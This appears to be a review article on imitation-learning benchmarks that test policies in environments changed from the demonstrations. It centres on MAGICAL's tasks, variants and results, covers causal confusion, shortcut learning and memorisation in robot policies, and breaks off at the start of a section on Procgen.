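# Benchmarks for imitation learning in environments that differ from the demonstrations

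## What does it mean for an imitator to generalise, and why change the environment to test it?

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task using recordings of the task done well. Engineers use it when the rules for a task are hard to write down. For example, a person can steer a robot arm through folding a towel far more easily than she can list the position of every joint or give a formula for neatness. Researchers compare methods using benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Most older benchmarks test the machine in the same surroundings as the recordings, but a newer group deliberately changes the surroundings first.

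*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a new domestic robot whose owner spends a few hours steering it by remote control through the laundry, the watering and the feeding of a pet salamander. The robot must then do these chores alone. It must drop the bloodworms inside the salamander's tank, not next to it, and presumably must still do so after somebody has drawn the curtains or moved the tank to another shelf.

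### The basic terms

A demonstration is a recording of a person or a scripted expert program performing the task once, stored as observations (camera images, joint positions) paired with actions. The robot learns a policy from these demonstrations, which is a rule that maps its observations and any instruction to an action. Li, Chapin and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning*, write this as $a_t = \pi(o_t, g)$, where $a_t$ and $o_t$ are the action and observation at time $t$, and $g$ is the goal, such as a sentence. The aim is for the policy $\pi$ to act as the expert would.

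Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to train an imitator, treats the demonstrations as an unordered set of observation-action pairs and uses supervised learning to make the policy give high probability to the demonstrator's actions. It minimises the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid o)$, which is zero when the policy gives the demonstrated action probability 1 and grows as that probability falls. Adversarial imitation instead trains a second network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and trains the policy until the two are hard to tell apart. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function, a numerical score under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, and derives a policy from it.

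Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which turn images and an instruction into robot movements. They usually build on a network that was already trained extensively on pictures and text. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLA called π0.5, which combines such a network with a smaller part that converts the network's output into short sequences of motor commands.

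The usual measure of a policy is its success rate, the share of attempts in which it completes the task. The policy has to be run to measure this, but its accuracy at predicting the expert's actions can be misleading. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) cites a driving experiment that compared a policy given the car's past trajectory as an extra input with one that wasn't. The policy with the extra input predicted recorded actions better, but when it controlled the car, it drove only a little over half as far as the other.

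An imitator generalises to the extent that it still succeeds in conditions absent from its demonstrations. The generalisation gap puts a number on the shortfall:

$$\text{gap} = P_{\text{train}} - P_{\text{shifted}}$$

The generalisation gap is $P_{\text{train}} - P_{\text{shifted}}$, where $P_{\text{train}}$ is the success rate in the training conditions and $P_{\text{shifted}}$ is the rate after a change. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured this gap on a real robot that picked up named objects from a cabinet top. They changed one factor of variation (a separately adjustable property of the scene) at a time. Without changes, the robot succeeded in 91.7% of trials. With patterned paper over the cabinet top, it succeeded in 52.8%, a gap of 38.9 percentage points. With the same kind of paper on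 the wall behind instead, it succeeded in 88.9%, a gap of 2.8 points. They ran only two trials per object in each condition, so the smaller gap may well be due to chance, but the larger one is hard to explain that way.

A small gap does not always mean that a policy generalises well, since a policy that rarely succeeds cannot drop far, so one needs the success rates both before and after the change. Kowshik and colleagues trained two policies from the same single demonstration per task, one by cloning alone and the other with further practice by trial and error. They then swapped the target object for a differently shaped one of the same kind. The cloned policy's success rate fell from 25.8% to 6.3%, and the practised policy's fell from 92.5% to 29.0%. The practised policy has three times the gap but succeeds more than four times as often in the changed scene.

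### Same behaviour or new behaviour

Drawing the curtains in the salamander's room changes what the camera sees, but the arm should still move the same way. If the tank is on another shelf, the arm has to move differently.

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) defines a task by a range of starting states, an instruction, and a success function that returns 1 or 0 for a completed run. A change to the task is visual if the starting images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if the expert would have to act differently. One change can be several of these at once. In the paper's example task, "put carrot on plate", changing the plate's colour is purely visual because the expert makes the same motion. Moving the carrot is both visual and behavioural, because the images differ and the expert has to reach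 somewhere else. A change can also be behavioural without being visual, as with a heavier carrot that needs a firmer grip.

Perceptual invariance means acting as before when only the appearance has changed. It is useful, but it does not prove generalisation on its own, because the easiest way to achieve it is to ignore the cameras. A robot that replayed one stored motion would score the same with any plate, tablecloth or lighting, but it would fail if someone moved the carrot far enough. A competent policy has to ignore some differences and respond to others, and a benchmark that varies only colours and textures tests only the first ability.

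In experiments, imitators cope better with superficial changes than with changes that require different behaviour. Toyer and colleagues trained small networks in a two-dimensional simulated world. They found that standard remedies for overfitting, such as training on randomly altered images, produced narrow perceptual invariances but did not make policies generalise to situations that called for substantially different behaviour. Six years later, Kowshik and colleagues found much the same division with a large pretrained VLA on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. After one demonstration and a period of practice, the policy kept most of its success under new colours, new textures and reworded instructions, but when they swapped the starting positions of two objects, average success over five tasks fell from 88.7% to 0%.

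How large a change looks is a poor guide to how much it lowers success. When they substituted a bowl of another shape in a task of putting a bowl in a drawer, success fell from 98.7% to 90.7%. A change of shape in a task of putting soup and cream cheese in a basket lowered it from 99.3% to 2.7%. They attribute the difference to the old grasp still working in the first case but not in the second. A single demonstration is extremely narrow training data, and they report that broader demonstrations make policies more robust. The zero result shows what a policy can fail to learn from one demonstration and practice around it, but it does not set an upper limit for VLAs in general.

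### Why demonstrations from one setting are ambiguous

Suppose the salamander's tank stood on the left-hand shelf, beside a blue lamp, in every recording. The goals "drop the worms in the tank", "drop the worms at this point in the room" and "drop the worms beside the lamp" then call for the same actions, so behavioural cloning gives all three the same loss. Anything constant across the demonstrations could be part of the goal, and more recordings of the room arranged this way do not help tell the three goals apart.

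The owner never notices the ambiguity because she knows what she meant. *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on visual imitation, gives a similar example with a cup and a bowl. The human knows that only the cup matters, but the robot may learn to track the bowl, or to infer the cup's position from the bowl.

False cues of this kind can also come from the demonstrator's own actions. De Haan and colleagues describe a driving policy whose camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the cloned policy brakes when the light is on. This is useless on the road, because the light comes on only after the car has begun to brake. They point out that false cues do no harm as long as training and test conditions match, since the correlation still holds. In this case the correlation fails even on the same road, because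 the policy has replaced the human driver.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced the effect with a real arm in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. They trained π0, a VLA, further on two sets of recordings. One set paired camera position A with one instruction, and the other paired position B with a second instruction. When they gave the second instruction from position A, the arm carried out the first task, because the policy had learned to select the task by viewpoint instead of by instruction.

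They also give a formula for how closely the viewpoint and the task go together in such data. For two sets of recordings with no viewpoint and no task in common, the normalised mutual information between the two (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if each fully determines the other) is

$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{4 + C}$$

where $C$ adds up the entropy, a measure of variety in bits, of viewpoints and tasks within each set. With one viewpoint and one task per set, $C = 0$ and $\bar{I} = 1$. With four equally common viewpoints per set, $C = 4$ and $\bar{I}$ falls to one half. But even then every viewpoint belongs to exactly one task, so the shortcut still works on all the training data; it has only become more complicated to learn. What removes it is overlap. Xing and colleagues added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both camera positions, and success on the unfamiliar pairings rose from 0.2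 to 0.75.

Theorists of inverse reinforcement learning have studied a stricter version of the problem, asking when behaviour reveals the demonstrator's reward function. Unlike a copied policy, a reward function can carry over to an environment that works differently. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), part of the ambiguity about the reward comes from watching the demonstrator in too few environments. A learner that can watch in any environment it chooses can recover a reward over $d$ states to within an error $\epsilon$, using a number of environments that grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that, for a particular mathematical model of the demonstrator, two sufficiently different environments are typically enough. However, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple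 experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that when certain outside variables are present, no number of experts is enough.

When all the demonstrations come from a single room, there is no such second environment, so the learner has to rely on assumptions from elsewhere about what usually matters. People seem able to do this. Toyer and colleagues cite a study in which 14-month-old infants imitated what they had seen someone do with an object even after its colour or shape, or the look of the room, had changed.

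### What a score in the training environment is worth

If the test is in the same room as the demonstrations, with nothing moved, the robot that aims for the tank and the robot that aims for a point beside the lamp get the same score. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, showed how little a policy needs to do well under such conditions, on simulated control tasks that researchers commonly use to evaluate imitation learning.

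In MountainCar, a car has to build up momentum to get out of a valley. It loses reward as time passes, so a score nearer zero is better, and the task counts as solved at an average of −110. Gavenski and Rodrigues recorded the actions of one expert run, which scored −106.45, and replayed them in 100 new episodes. The replays averaged −104.87, slightly better than the original run, although the actions did not depend on where the car was. Replaying a fixed sequence therefore passes a test that is supposed to show a learned skill.

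The reason is that the new episodes start in almost the same states as the training episodes. For 100,000 newly generated starting states, the average distance to the closest start in the training data was 0.0021, summed over the numbers that describe the car's state.

Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is a harder task with starting states that lie further apart, and Gavenski and Rodrigues used a slightly less crude method for it. At each step they found the most similar state in the expert's recordings and copied the action stored with it. This earned 3530 on average, against the expert's 3536. Unlike blind replay, this method responds to the current state and so counts as a policy, but it contains nothing about the task beyond the recordings. Gavenski and Rodrigues conclude that these environments are lenient about which actions an agent takes.

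Something similar happens on real robots. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place. They used a diffusion policy, a popular type that produces a sequence of actions by gradually refining random noise. The robot grasped the cup every time at the training positions. When they put the cup between those positions, the policy reproduced one of the neighbouring motions almost exactly instead of blending them. When they replaced a camera image with a picture of a cat, it still produced a motion from the training data. They limit the finding to small datasets, and they regard this memorisation as a strength where data is scarce. However, the perfect success rate at the training positions does not show that the policy is memorising.

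A policy without general skill can also score high on a large modern benchmark. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately small model that cannot read instructions and receives only a task number. It scored 99.0% on one part of LIBERO, where the best published result was 99.8%. On RoboCasa, a kitchen benchmark with more varied scenes, the same design scored 18.8% against a best of 79.2%. They note that a capable policy would also score high on LIBERO, so a high score there does not show whether a policy has general skill.

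To separate them, a benchmark has to change something that makes the memorised answer wrong. MAGICAL records every demonstration of a task in one fixed arrangement, then tests with other positions, colours, shapes and numbers of objects. Gavenski and Rodrigues built Labyrinth, a maze benchmark that can keep whole wall layouts out of the training data, so an agent that repeats a memorised sequence of turns will often hit a wall.

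## How does MAGICAL test whether the demonstrator's intent was learned?

In MAGICAL (Multitask Assessment of Generalisation in Imitative Control Algorithms), Toyer and colleagues usually change only one aspect of the scene at a time. If the learner's score stays high with new shapes but drops sharply with new positions, that is a clue to what it learned from the demonstrations.

### The formal setup

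A MAGICAL task has three parts:

$$\mathcal{T} = (S, v^D, \mathcal{V})$$

Here $S$ is a scoring function, $v^D$ is the demonstration variant, and $\mathcal{V}$ is a set of test variants for which the learner gets no demonstrations. $S$ takes a trajectory $\tau$, the full list of states and actions in one attempt, and returns a number between 0 and 1. A robot that does nothing scores 0 and a perfect demonstrator scores 1.

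Each variant is also a triple, $v = (p_0, p_\rho, H)$. At the start of an attempt, the simulator draws a starting state from the distribution $p_0$ and a set of physical properties, such as friction and motor strength, from the distribution $p_\rho$. The robot observes an image of the scene but not the physical properties. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps in an attempt and is the same for every variant of a task. No attempt ends early, because stopping at the moment of success would reveal the goal.

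Toyer and colleagues note that all demonstrations of a task share one starting state. If each possible starting state counts as a data point, the problem can be seen as ordinary generalisation from a single example, since the learner has seen only one starting state and has to cope with the others.

### A flat world with eight tasks

The world is a flat square, 2 units on a side. It contains a small robot with a gripper, blocks that the robot can push, and coloured rectangles, called goal regions, that it can drive over. Blocks are red, green, blue or yellow squares, pentagons, stars or circles. The robot has 18 actions, which combine opening or closing the gripper with driving and turning. Toyer and colleagues kept the list short so that people could give demonstrations with a keyboard.

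| Task | What the robot has to do | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| MoveToCorner | Push the only block from the bottom right corner to the top left | 80 |
| MoveToRegion | Drive into the only goal region and stay there | 40 |
| MatchRegions | Push every block of the goal region's colour into it, and no others | 120 |
| MakeLine | Arrange all the blocks in a line, anywhere and at any angle | 180 |
| FindDupe | Find a copy of the block that is already in the goal region and push it in too | 100 |
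| FixColour | Find the one block whose colour differs from its region's and push it out into empty space | 60 |
| ClusterColour | Sort a jumble of blocks into groups by colour | 320 |
| ClusterShape | Sort a jumble of blocks into groups by shape | 320 |

At eight steps per second, the longest attempts last 40 seconds.

Some of the scoring functions give partial credit. For MatchRegions the score is

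$$S(\tau) = \frac{|T \cap R|}{|T|} \times \left(1 - \frac{|D \cap R|}{|R|}\right)$$

where $T$ is the set of target blocks (those of the region's colour), $D$ is the set of all other blocks, and $R$ is the set of blocks inside the region at the end. Suppose there are two targets and three other blocks. A robot that brings in one target and nothing else scores 1/2. A robot that sweeps in all five blocks scores $1 \times (1 - 3/5) = 0.4$, so indiscriminate tidying doesn't pay.

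Other tasks are stricter. FixColour gives a score of either 1 or 0. MakeLine gives 0.5 if exactly one block is out of line and 0 if more are. The two sorting tasks give 0 unless more than half the blocks are in the right groups.

All eight scores depend on where things are at the end of the attempt (FixColour also compares this with the start), so MAGICAL can only detect intent about the result. If the demonstrator always took a wide path around the other blocks to avoid scratching them, a robot that drove straight through them and left everything in the right place would still get full marks.

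### Seven ways to change the scene

| Variant | What changes | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Jitter | Positions and angles shift by up to 5% of their range | The policy has memorised a motion in detail |
| Layout | The robot, blocks and goal regions start anywhere | The policy has tied the task to particular places |
| Colour | Blocks and goal regions get new colours | The policy depends on a colour it should ignore, or misses a colour cue it should use |
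| Shape | Blocks get new shapes | The same, for shape |
| CountPlus | The number of blocks changes, along with shapes, colours and positions | The policy cannot handle a larger or smaller version of the task |
| Dynamics | Friction and motor force change slightly | The policy relies on exact physics and does not correct itself |
| All | Every change that the task allows, at once | Nothing specific |

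CountPlus randomises layout, colour and shape as well as the number of objects, according to the documentation of the released software, *Multitask Assessment of Generalisation in Imitative Control Algorithms (MAGICAL)* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020). This makes it harder to interpret than its name suggests, because a policy that already fails on Layout will also fail on CountPlus, whether or not it could cope with an extra block.

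The FixColour task is a useful example of how the variants work. Suppose the demonstrations show a blue block in a green region at the upper left, while every other block matches the colour of its region. The demonstrator pushes the blue block out. This behaviour is consistent with at least four goals: push out the block at the upper left, push out the blue block, empty the green region, or push out whichever block does not match its region.

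Under Jitter, all four goals still pick out the same block, so a policy fails only if its motion is too rigid. Under Shape, the blue square might become a blue star, and the policy should behave as before. Layout moves the regions, so the first goal no longer works, but a robot that looks for blue, or for the green region, still chooses the right block. Colour reassigns the colours, so the odd block might now be a yellow one in a red region, and only the fourth goal is still reliable. A good policy has to check whether the block and region colours match, regardless of which colours are present.

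In MoveToRegion, by contrast, colour is irrelevant to the task. The robot has to drive into the only goal region, and the Colour variant changes only that region's colour.

### What the 2020 experiment found

Toyer and colleagues recorded 25 demonstrations of each task themselves, deliberately using several strategies. They trained each method five times per task, each time with a different random seed and 10 randomly chosen demonstrations. They then ran each trained policy 100 times on every variant.

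One method was behavioural cloning. The other was generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a popular form of adversarial imitation. GAIL trains a policy $\pi_\theta$ against a second network, the discriminator $D_\psi$, on the objective

$$\max_\theta \min_\psi \; -\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\log D_\psi(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\log(1 - D_\psi(s,a))] + \lambda H(\pi_\theta)$$

$D_\psi(s,a)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ came from the learner rather than the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$. Training adjusts $\psi$ to help the discriminator tell the two apart, and $\theta$ to lower the estimate on the policy's own behaviour. The last term rewards the policy for varied actions, and $H$ here is entropy, not the horizon. Unlike a cloned policy, a GAIL policy acts in the environment during training, for a million steps in these experiments,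 but only in the demonstration variant.

The table gives average scores over all tasks that have the variant, and the scores on FixColour alone.

| Setting | Cloning, all tasks | GAIL, all tasks | Cloning, FixColour | GAIL, FixColour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Jitter | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Layout | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Colour | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
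| Shape | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.97 |

Averaged across tasks, scores on the other three variants are about 0.6 for cloning and 0.7 for GAIL on Dynamics, 0.08 and 0.09 on CountPlus, and 0.19 for both on All.

GAIL scores almost perfectly on FixColour when the demonstrated motion still works, and poorly otherwise. Toyer and colleagues watched the policies and found that on this task the robot always drove in a similar forward arc, wherever it started. Even its score of 0.25 on Colour may overstate what it learned. If there were four regions and the odd block were equally likely to be in any of them, a robot that always emptied the same region would score 0.25 without having learned anything about matching.

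On MoveToCorner and FindDupe, the robot sometimes drove to one side of a block that had shifted only slightly. Toyer and colleagues describe the scores on Layout, CountPlus and All as near zero on every task except MoveToCorner and MoveToRegion. This is a fair description of most tasks but slightly too harsh overall, since GAIL got 0.32 on FixColour's Layout variant and both methods got 0.20 on MakeLine's.

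MAGICAL reports the surprising result that changes in colour caused more trouble than changes in shape. When a block had an unfamiliar colour, policies often froze or drove the wrong way. The clearest example is MoveToRegion, where GAIL's score fell from 1.00 in the demonstration variant to 0.40 when the region had a different colour.

The averages have large standard deviations, such as 0.64 ± 0.29 for cloning and 0.72 ± 0.35 for GAIL in the demonstration variant. Most of this spread comes from differences in difficulty between tasks. Cloning averaged 0.98 on MoveToCorner and 0.16 on ClusterColour, while its standard deviation between training runs was at most 0.14 on any one task. The large deviations are therefore not evidence that the drop on Layout was due to chance.

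The averages do not all cover the same tasks. MoveToCorner, one of the easiest, has no Layout variant. Excluding it from the demonstration average as well reduces the Layout gap from 0.50 to 0.45 for cloning and from 0.50 to 0.46 for GAIL, which does not change the conclusion.

### Which remedies helped

By default, Toyer and colleagues trained policies on randomly altered copies of the images, a technique called image augmentation. They shifted each image by up to 5% of its size, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, changed its colours slightly and added noise. When they trained without augmentation, cloning's score on Jitter fell from 0.56 to 0.37, but its score on Layout fell only from 0.14 to 0.12.

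This makes sense because Jitter moves objects by up to 5%, about as much as the augmentation moves the image, so a policy trained on augmented images has in effect been trained for Jitter. The augmentation does not produce anything like a block on the far side of the workspace.

The augmentation also rotated hues by at most 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees around the colour wheel, which is much less than the distance from red to green. Removing only the shifts and rotations lowered cloning's Colour score from 0.39 to 0.33, and removing the colour changes and noise as well lowered it no further. Shifting and rotating the images apparently improved the Colour score more than altering the colours did. Toyer and colleagues are not sure why, though they speculate that it led the networks to detect edges and corners without relying on a single colour channel.

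The camera view made a more interesting difference. By default the image is egocentric, meaning that it moves and turns with the robot. The alternative, an allocentric view, shows the whole workspace from a fixed position. On MoveToRegion, GAIL scored 1.00 in the demonstration variant with either view, but the two policies failed in opposite ways:

| View | Layout | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric (moves with the robot) | 0.71 | 0.40 |
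| Allocentric (fixed) | 0.08 | 0.95 |

Policies with the egocentric view tended to turn the robot until the region was straight ahead and then drive it forward. This works wherever the region is, as long as the robot recognises it. With the fixed view, the robot often spun on the spot or got stuck in a corner when the region was somewhere new.

The fixed-view policy's Layout score makes it more likely that the policy learned a route and hardly used the region than that it learned that colour does not matter. A policy that hardly uses the region can easily be invariant to its colour, so the Colour scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

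Toyer and colleagues also tried multi-task training, in which one network learns all eight tasks and only its last layer is specific to each. They hoped that training on several tasks would teach the network general facts, such as that objects come in different colours. It helped cloning on FixColour, where the demonstration score rose from 0.62 to 0.76. But it lowered cloning's Colour score from 0.96 to 0.73 on MoveToCorner and from 0.60 to 0.31 on FindDupe. They suggest that the network may have used colour to identify the task. GAIL did much worse with multi-task training, and its average score in the demonstration variant fell from 0.72 to 0.37.

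### Can ten demonstrations reveal the intent?

Strictly speaking, a learner can't determine the demonstrator's intent from demonstrations in one setting alone, because they are ambiguous. This affects GAIL as much as behavioural cloning, since GAIL also evaluates a policy only on its behaviour in the demonstration variant. Toyer and colleagues accept this and expect that a successful learner will need sources of information about the goal beyond demonstrations of a single task.

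MAGICAL sets the standard that a person who watched a handful of the demonstrations should be able to infer the goal well enough to solve the test variants. People bring a lot of knowledge to this. Someone who watched the FixColour recordings would probably guess that the blue block had to be removed because it was the only one that did not match. That goal explains the whole scene, whereas if the goal were to remove blue blocks, it would be a coincidence that everything else matched.

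Toyer and colleagues chose starting arrangements that rule out obvious misreadings of the demonstrator's intent, such as thinking that colour matters when it does not. Their demonstrations also differ from each other in informative ways. In ClusterColour, they built the groups in different places and in a different order in each demonstration, so neither the place nor the order can be the goal.

MAGICAL also leaves out variants in which even a person couldn't tell what the demonstrator intended. In MoveToCorner, for example, the block always starts near the bottom right. If it started somewhere else, nobody could tell whether the demonstrator wanted it in the top left corner or on the side opposite its starting point.

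Toyer and colleagues' claim that people could solve the test variants is plausible, but it rests on their own judgement. They report no trial with human observers, so there are no human scores to compare with the machines' scores.

A robot may also fail a test because it lacks the skill to do the task, even if it has learned what the demonstrator wanted. Toyer and colleagues intended existing methods to be able to solve every demonstration variant, so that generalisation would be the main difficulty, but this failed on three of the eight tasks. Even in the arrangement shown in the demonstrations, the better of the two methods scored 0.48 on MakeLine, 0.44 on ClusterShape and 0.16 on ClusterColour. A robot that can't sort the blocks in that arrangement will not sort them in a new one, so its score of 0.01 on Layout is no evidence about whether it learned the intent.

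The tasks that GAIL had mastered are more informative. Its score on FindDupe fell from 0.98 in the demonstration variant to 0.10 on Layout, and its score on MatchRegions fell from 0.94 to 0.21. Even these policies could in principle have had the right goal but lacked the skill to reach it from a new position. The repeated arc on FixColour makes this unlikely for that task, since a policy with the right goal would at least start moving the robot towards the odd block.

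### What the reviewers objected to

Toyer and colleagues presented the paper at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. The first anonymous reviewer argued that the paper tested the wrong thing. Standard imitation learning assumes that the robot will work in the same environment in which it learned, so the reviewer expected cloning and GAIL to fail when the environment changed. The reviewer considered this a different problem, robust imitation learning, and said it should be described that way.

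The reviewer was right about the definitions. Toyer and colleagues adopted the term and thanked the reviewers in the published paper for clarifying the distinction. The results are informative despite the objection. The assumption implies that these methods have no guarantee in a changed world, but not which changes will hurt performance most. Nobody would have expected from it that GAIL would beat cloning on Layout and lose to it on Colour.

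The same reviewer asked for evidence that the benchmark ranks methods sensibly, and for results from more methods. Toyer and colleagues replied that most existing methods do not aim at generalisation, so it was unclear in advance what a sensible ranking would be. They added two methods. A version of GAIL with a different measure of distance between learner and expert averaged 0.42 in the demonstration variant and 0.14 on Layout, worse than ordinary GAIL on both. Apprenticeship learning, an older method that tries to match average features of the expert's behaviour, scored 0.00 in the demonstration variant of every task except MoveToRegion. The reviewer raised the paper's mark to 6 but still found the case for how MAGICAL distinguishes between algorithms too weak. The complaint seems fair, because four methods that all fail on Layout provide little basis for a ranking.

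Another reviewer of Toyer and colleagues' paper found the tasks very artificial and doubted that a method that did well on them would be any use for feeding a salamander. The reviewer also thought that a new benchmark should be too hard for existing methods. Toyer and colleagues replied that they had meant only the demonstration variants to be easy, and the reviewer raised the score to 7. The doubt about artificiality is harder to settle. The paper reports no tests on a physical robot, so it contains no evidence on whether MAGICAL scores carry over to one.

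A more favourable reviewer pointed out that MAGICAL suits only methods that learn from recordings alone. It doesn't accommodate methods such as DAgger, in which the expert keeps advising the learner during training. This matters because asking is the natural way to resolve an ambiguity. A robot that could ask "the blue one, or the one that doesn't match?" would need only one answer to resolve it. Toyer and colleagues concede that an imitation learner's inability to ask limits how well it can learn the right objective.

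### What later researchers did with MAGICAL

Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2022), including some of the same researchers, used the benchmark again in *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* to study whether a policy would need fewer demonstrations if its network first learned to interpret images in general. Representation learning trains a network on a side task that needs no expert, such as reconstructing an image, predicting the next one, or recognising that two altered images are copies of the same original.

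They tested five such methods on ten tasks, three from MAGICAL and the rest from Procgen (a set of procedurally generated games) and a suite of simulated bodies. For each MAGICAL task they used five demonstrations, and for the side task they added 150,000 steps of random driving in the demonstration variant. Across the ten tasks, no method consistently improved on behavioural cloning with ordinary image augmentation.

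The table shows a pattern that the averages hide. It compares cloning with augmentation alone to cloning after each of the five kinds of pretraining (training on the side task first), for two of the MAGICAL tasks.

| Setting | MatchRegions, augmentation only | MatchRegions, with pretraining | MoveToRegion, augmentation only | MoveToRegion, with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0.76 | 0.68 to 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
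| Colour | 0.53 | 0.66 to 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| Shape | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.64 | no such variant | no such variant |
| Layout | 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.44 to 0.52 |
| Average of all settings | 0.43 | 0.41 to 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.81 to 0.83 |

On MatchRegions, pretraining clearly raised the score on Colour but lowered the scores on Shape and some other variants, so the average stayed almost the same. On MoveToRegion, it nearly eliminated the colour problem but made Layout worse. Someone who saw only the averages would have concluded that pretraining did nothing on MatchRegions and helped on MoveToRegion.

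The pretrained policies do as well on MatchRegions with new colours as with the old ones, but they seem more likely to be pushing blocks from the same places as before, no longer disturbed by unfamiliar colours, than to have learned that blocks should match the region. A policy that had learned this should collect at least some of the right blocks when they move, and the Layout score is still 0.04 or 0.05. Pushing blocks from the same places would earn points only if the matching blocks mostly stay in place when the colours change, which is not clear from either paper's description of the Colour variant.

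On MoveToRegion, cloning scored 0.84 on Colour without augmentation and 0.54 with it. Toyer and colleagues had found a difference in the same direction on this task, 0.75 against 0.60. So augmentation, a standard remedy for overfitting, can increase a policy's dependence on an irrelevant colour.

Chen and colleagues suggest a reason why representation learning helps less with imitation than with recognising objects in photographs. A bird and a car look very different, so a network that captures the most obvious differences between images has learned most of what it needs to tell them apart. In MAGICAL, the choice between turning left and turning right can depend on a few degrees in the robot's heading, which barely change the image. Pretraining on obvious differences may well miss the small ones that determine the action.

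Their baseline also gives a rough idea of how much it helps to add demonstrations from the same starting state. On MatchRegions, cloning with five demonstrations scored 0.76 in the demonstration variant and 0.05 on Layout, while Toyer and colleagues got 0.77 and 0.07 with ten. The two papers used different training settings, so this is not a clean comparison, but it fits the argument that repeating the same scene does not resolve its ambiguities.

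Most of the other work that built on MAGICAL tested something different. *XIRL* (2021) introduced a variant called X-MAGICAL, which varies the robot's body and has a single task, pushing three objects into a zone. A robot with a long stick can sweep up several blocks at once, while one with a gripper may have to fetch them separately, so the learner has to work out the purpose of the demonstrated movements instead of copying them. In *XIRL*, the learner infers a reward function from the demonstrations and then practises with its own body until it scores well on that reward. This practice makes X-MAGICAL a different test from MAGICAL, where a policy must handle the new setting without practising in it first.

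Other researchers used the offshoot. *Learn what matters* (2022) had a robot with a gripper and a robot with a long stick learn from each other's demonstrations. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (2022) reintroduced a change of environment, learning the reward in one version and practising in another. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) added difficulty by including some poor demonstrations.

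Researchers now cite MAGICAL more than they run it. *Learning dissection trajectories from expert surgical videos via imitation learning* (2025), for example, mentions MAGICAL's main finding in a review of earlier work. Searches found no MAGICAL score for a VLA or any other modern pretrained model.

Pretrained models have a large store of knowledge about what people usually want, which the learners of 2020 lacked. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) suggests one way to use it. A vision-language model looks at one to three demonstrations and proposes short programs that might explain them. A planner then checks how well each program accounts for what the demonstrator did, and the model revises its proposals. The method generalised to new objects and layouts in a two-dimensional benchmark designed to isolate the inference of intent, and on a real robot arm. On the arm, it raised success rates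 by 34% with one demonstration and 28% with three, compared with letting the model plan directly.

So the 2020 scores can't be used as estimates of how current models would score. We also can't assume that pretraining would solve the Layout variant, because the pretrained VLA that Kowshik and colleagues tested on LIBERO failed whenever two objects had swapped places.

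## What do procedurally generated games and mazes show about imitators?

In MAGICAL, all the demonstrations of a task come from a single arrangement. A learner might do better with demonstrations from hundreds of arrangements, but designing these by hand would take far too long. In procedural generation, a program builds each level from random numbers. The program starts from a whole number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same level. Researchers can therefore train a policy on levels from one set of seeds, such as 0 to 199, and test it on levels from other seeds.

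### Procgen and how to record an expert on it

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple two-dimensional video games. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese. In Heist, the player collects coloured keys to open the locks in front of a gem. Every game shows the player a 64 by 64 pixel image and accepts the same 15 actions. Each level's seed determines the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear.

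Procgen was built for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from the points it scores. The recommended training set is 500 levels at the hard setting or 200 at the easy setting, which needs about an eighth of the computing power. Agents are then tested on new levels. In experiments, agents overfitted badly to small training sets and needed as many as 10,000 levels to perform as well on new levels as on the training ones. Agents trained on one fixed sequence of levels became competent at the first several, but a test on random sequences showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

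An imitator also needs demonstrations, which Procgen does not include. For *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) trained an expert agent for each game with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 25 million steps on levels 0 to 199. They then recorded a million transitions (single steps, each with an image, an action and a reward) from this agent on the same levels. The imitator learned only from these recordings. The researchers used its performance on levels 200 to 249 to choose training settings and decide when to stop training, then tested it on levels from 250 upwards.

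### How cloned policies do on new levels

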